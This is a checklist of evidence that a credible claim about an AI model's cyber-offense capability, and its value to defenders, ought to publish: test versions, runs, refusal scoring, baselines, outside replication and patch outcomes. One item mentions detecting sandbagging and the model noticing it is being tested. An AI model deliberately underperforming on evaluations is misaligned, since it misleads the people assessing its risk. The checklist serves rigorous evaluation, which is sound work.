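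### What a credible claim should publish

For the claim that a model is below Critical:

- the exact version tested, the date, and the events that would trigger a new test
- how the testers defined "hardened", "many" and "without human intervention", and the pass marks they fixed beforehand
- how many targets they tried and how they chose them, with the names held back until the flaws have patches
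- the number of runs on each target, every failure included, and the upper bound that follows
- the tools, time and computing budget, the number of agents, and how the agents shared results
- how often the model refused, and how the scoring treated refusals
- the result of the same test for a model already rated Critical
- what the testers did to detect sandbagging, and how often the model said it was in a test
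- how long experts needed to finish its incomplete exploits
- which outsiders repeated any of this, how much time they had, and whether the developer could edit their findings

For the claim that it helps defenders:

- how the researchers assigned teams, and what tools the teams without the model had
- confirmed flaws and false alarms for every group, by severity
- the time from each report to a working patch, including reviewers' hours
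- how many patches failed against a fresh attack or broke something else
- how many users had installed the fixes three months later
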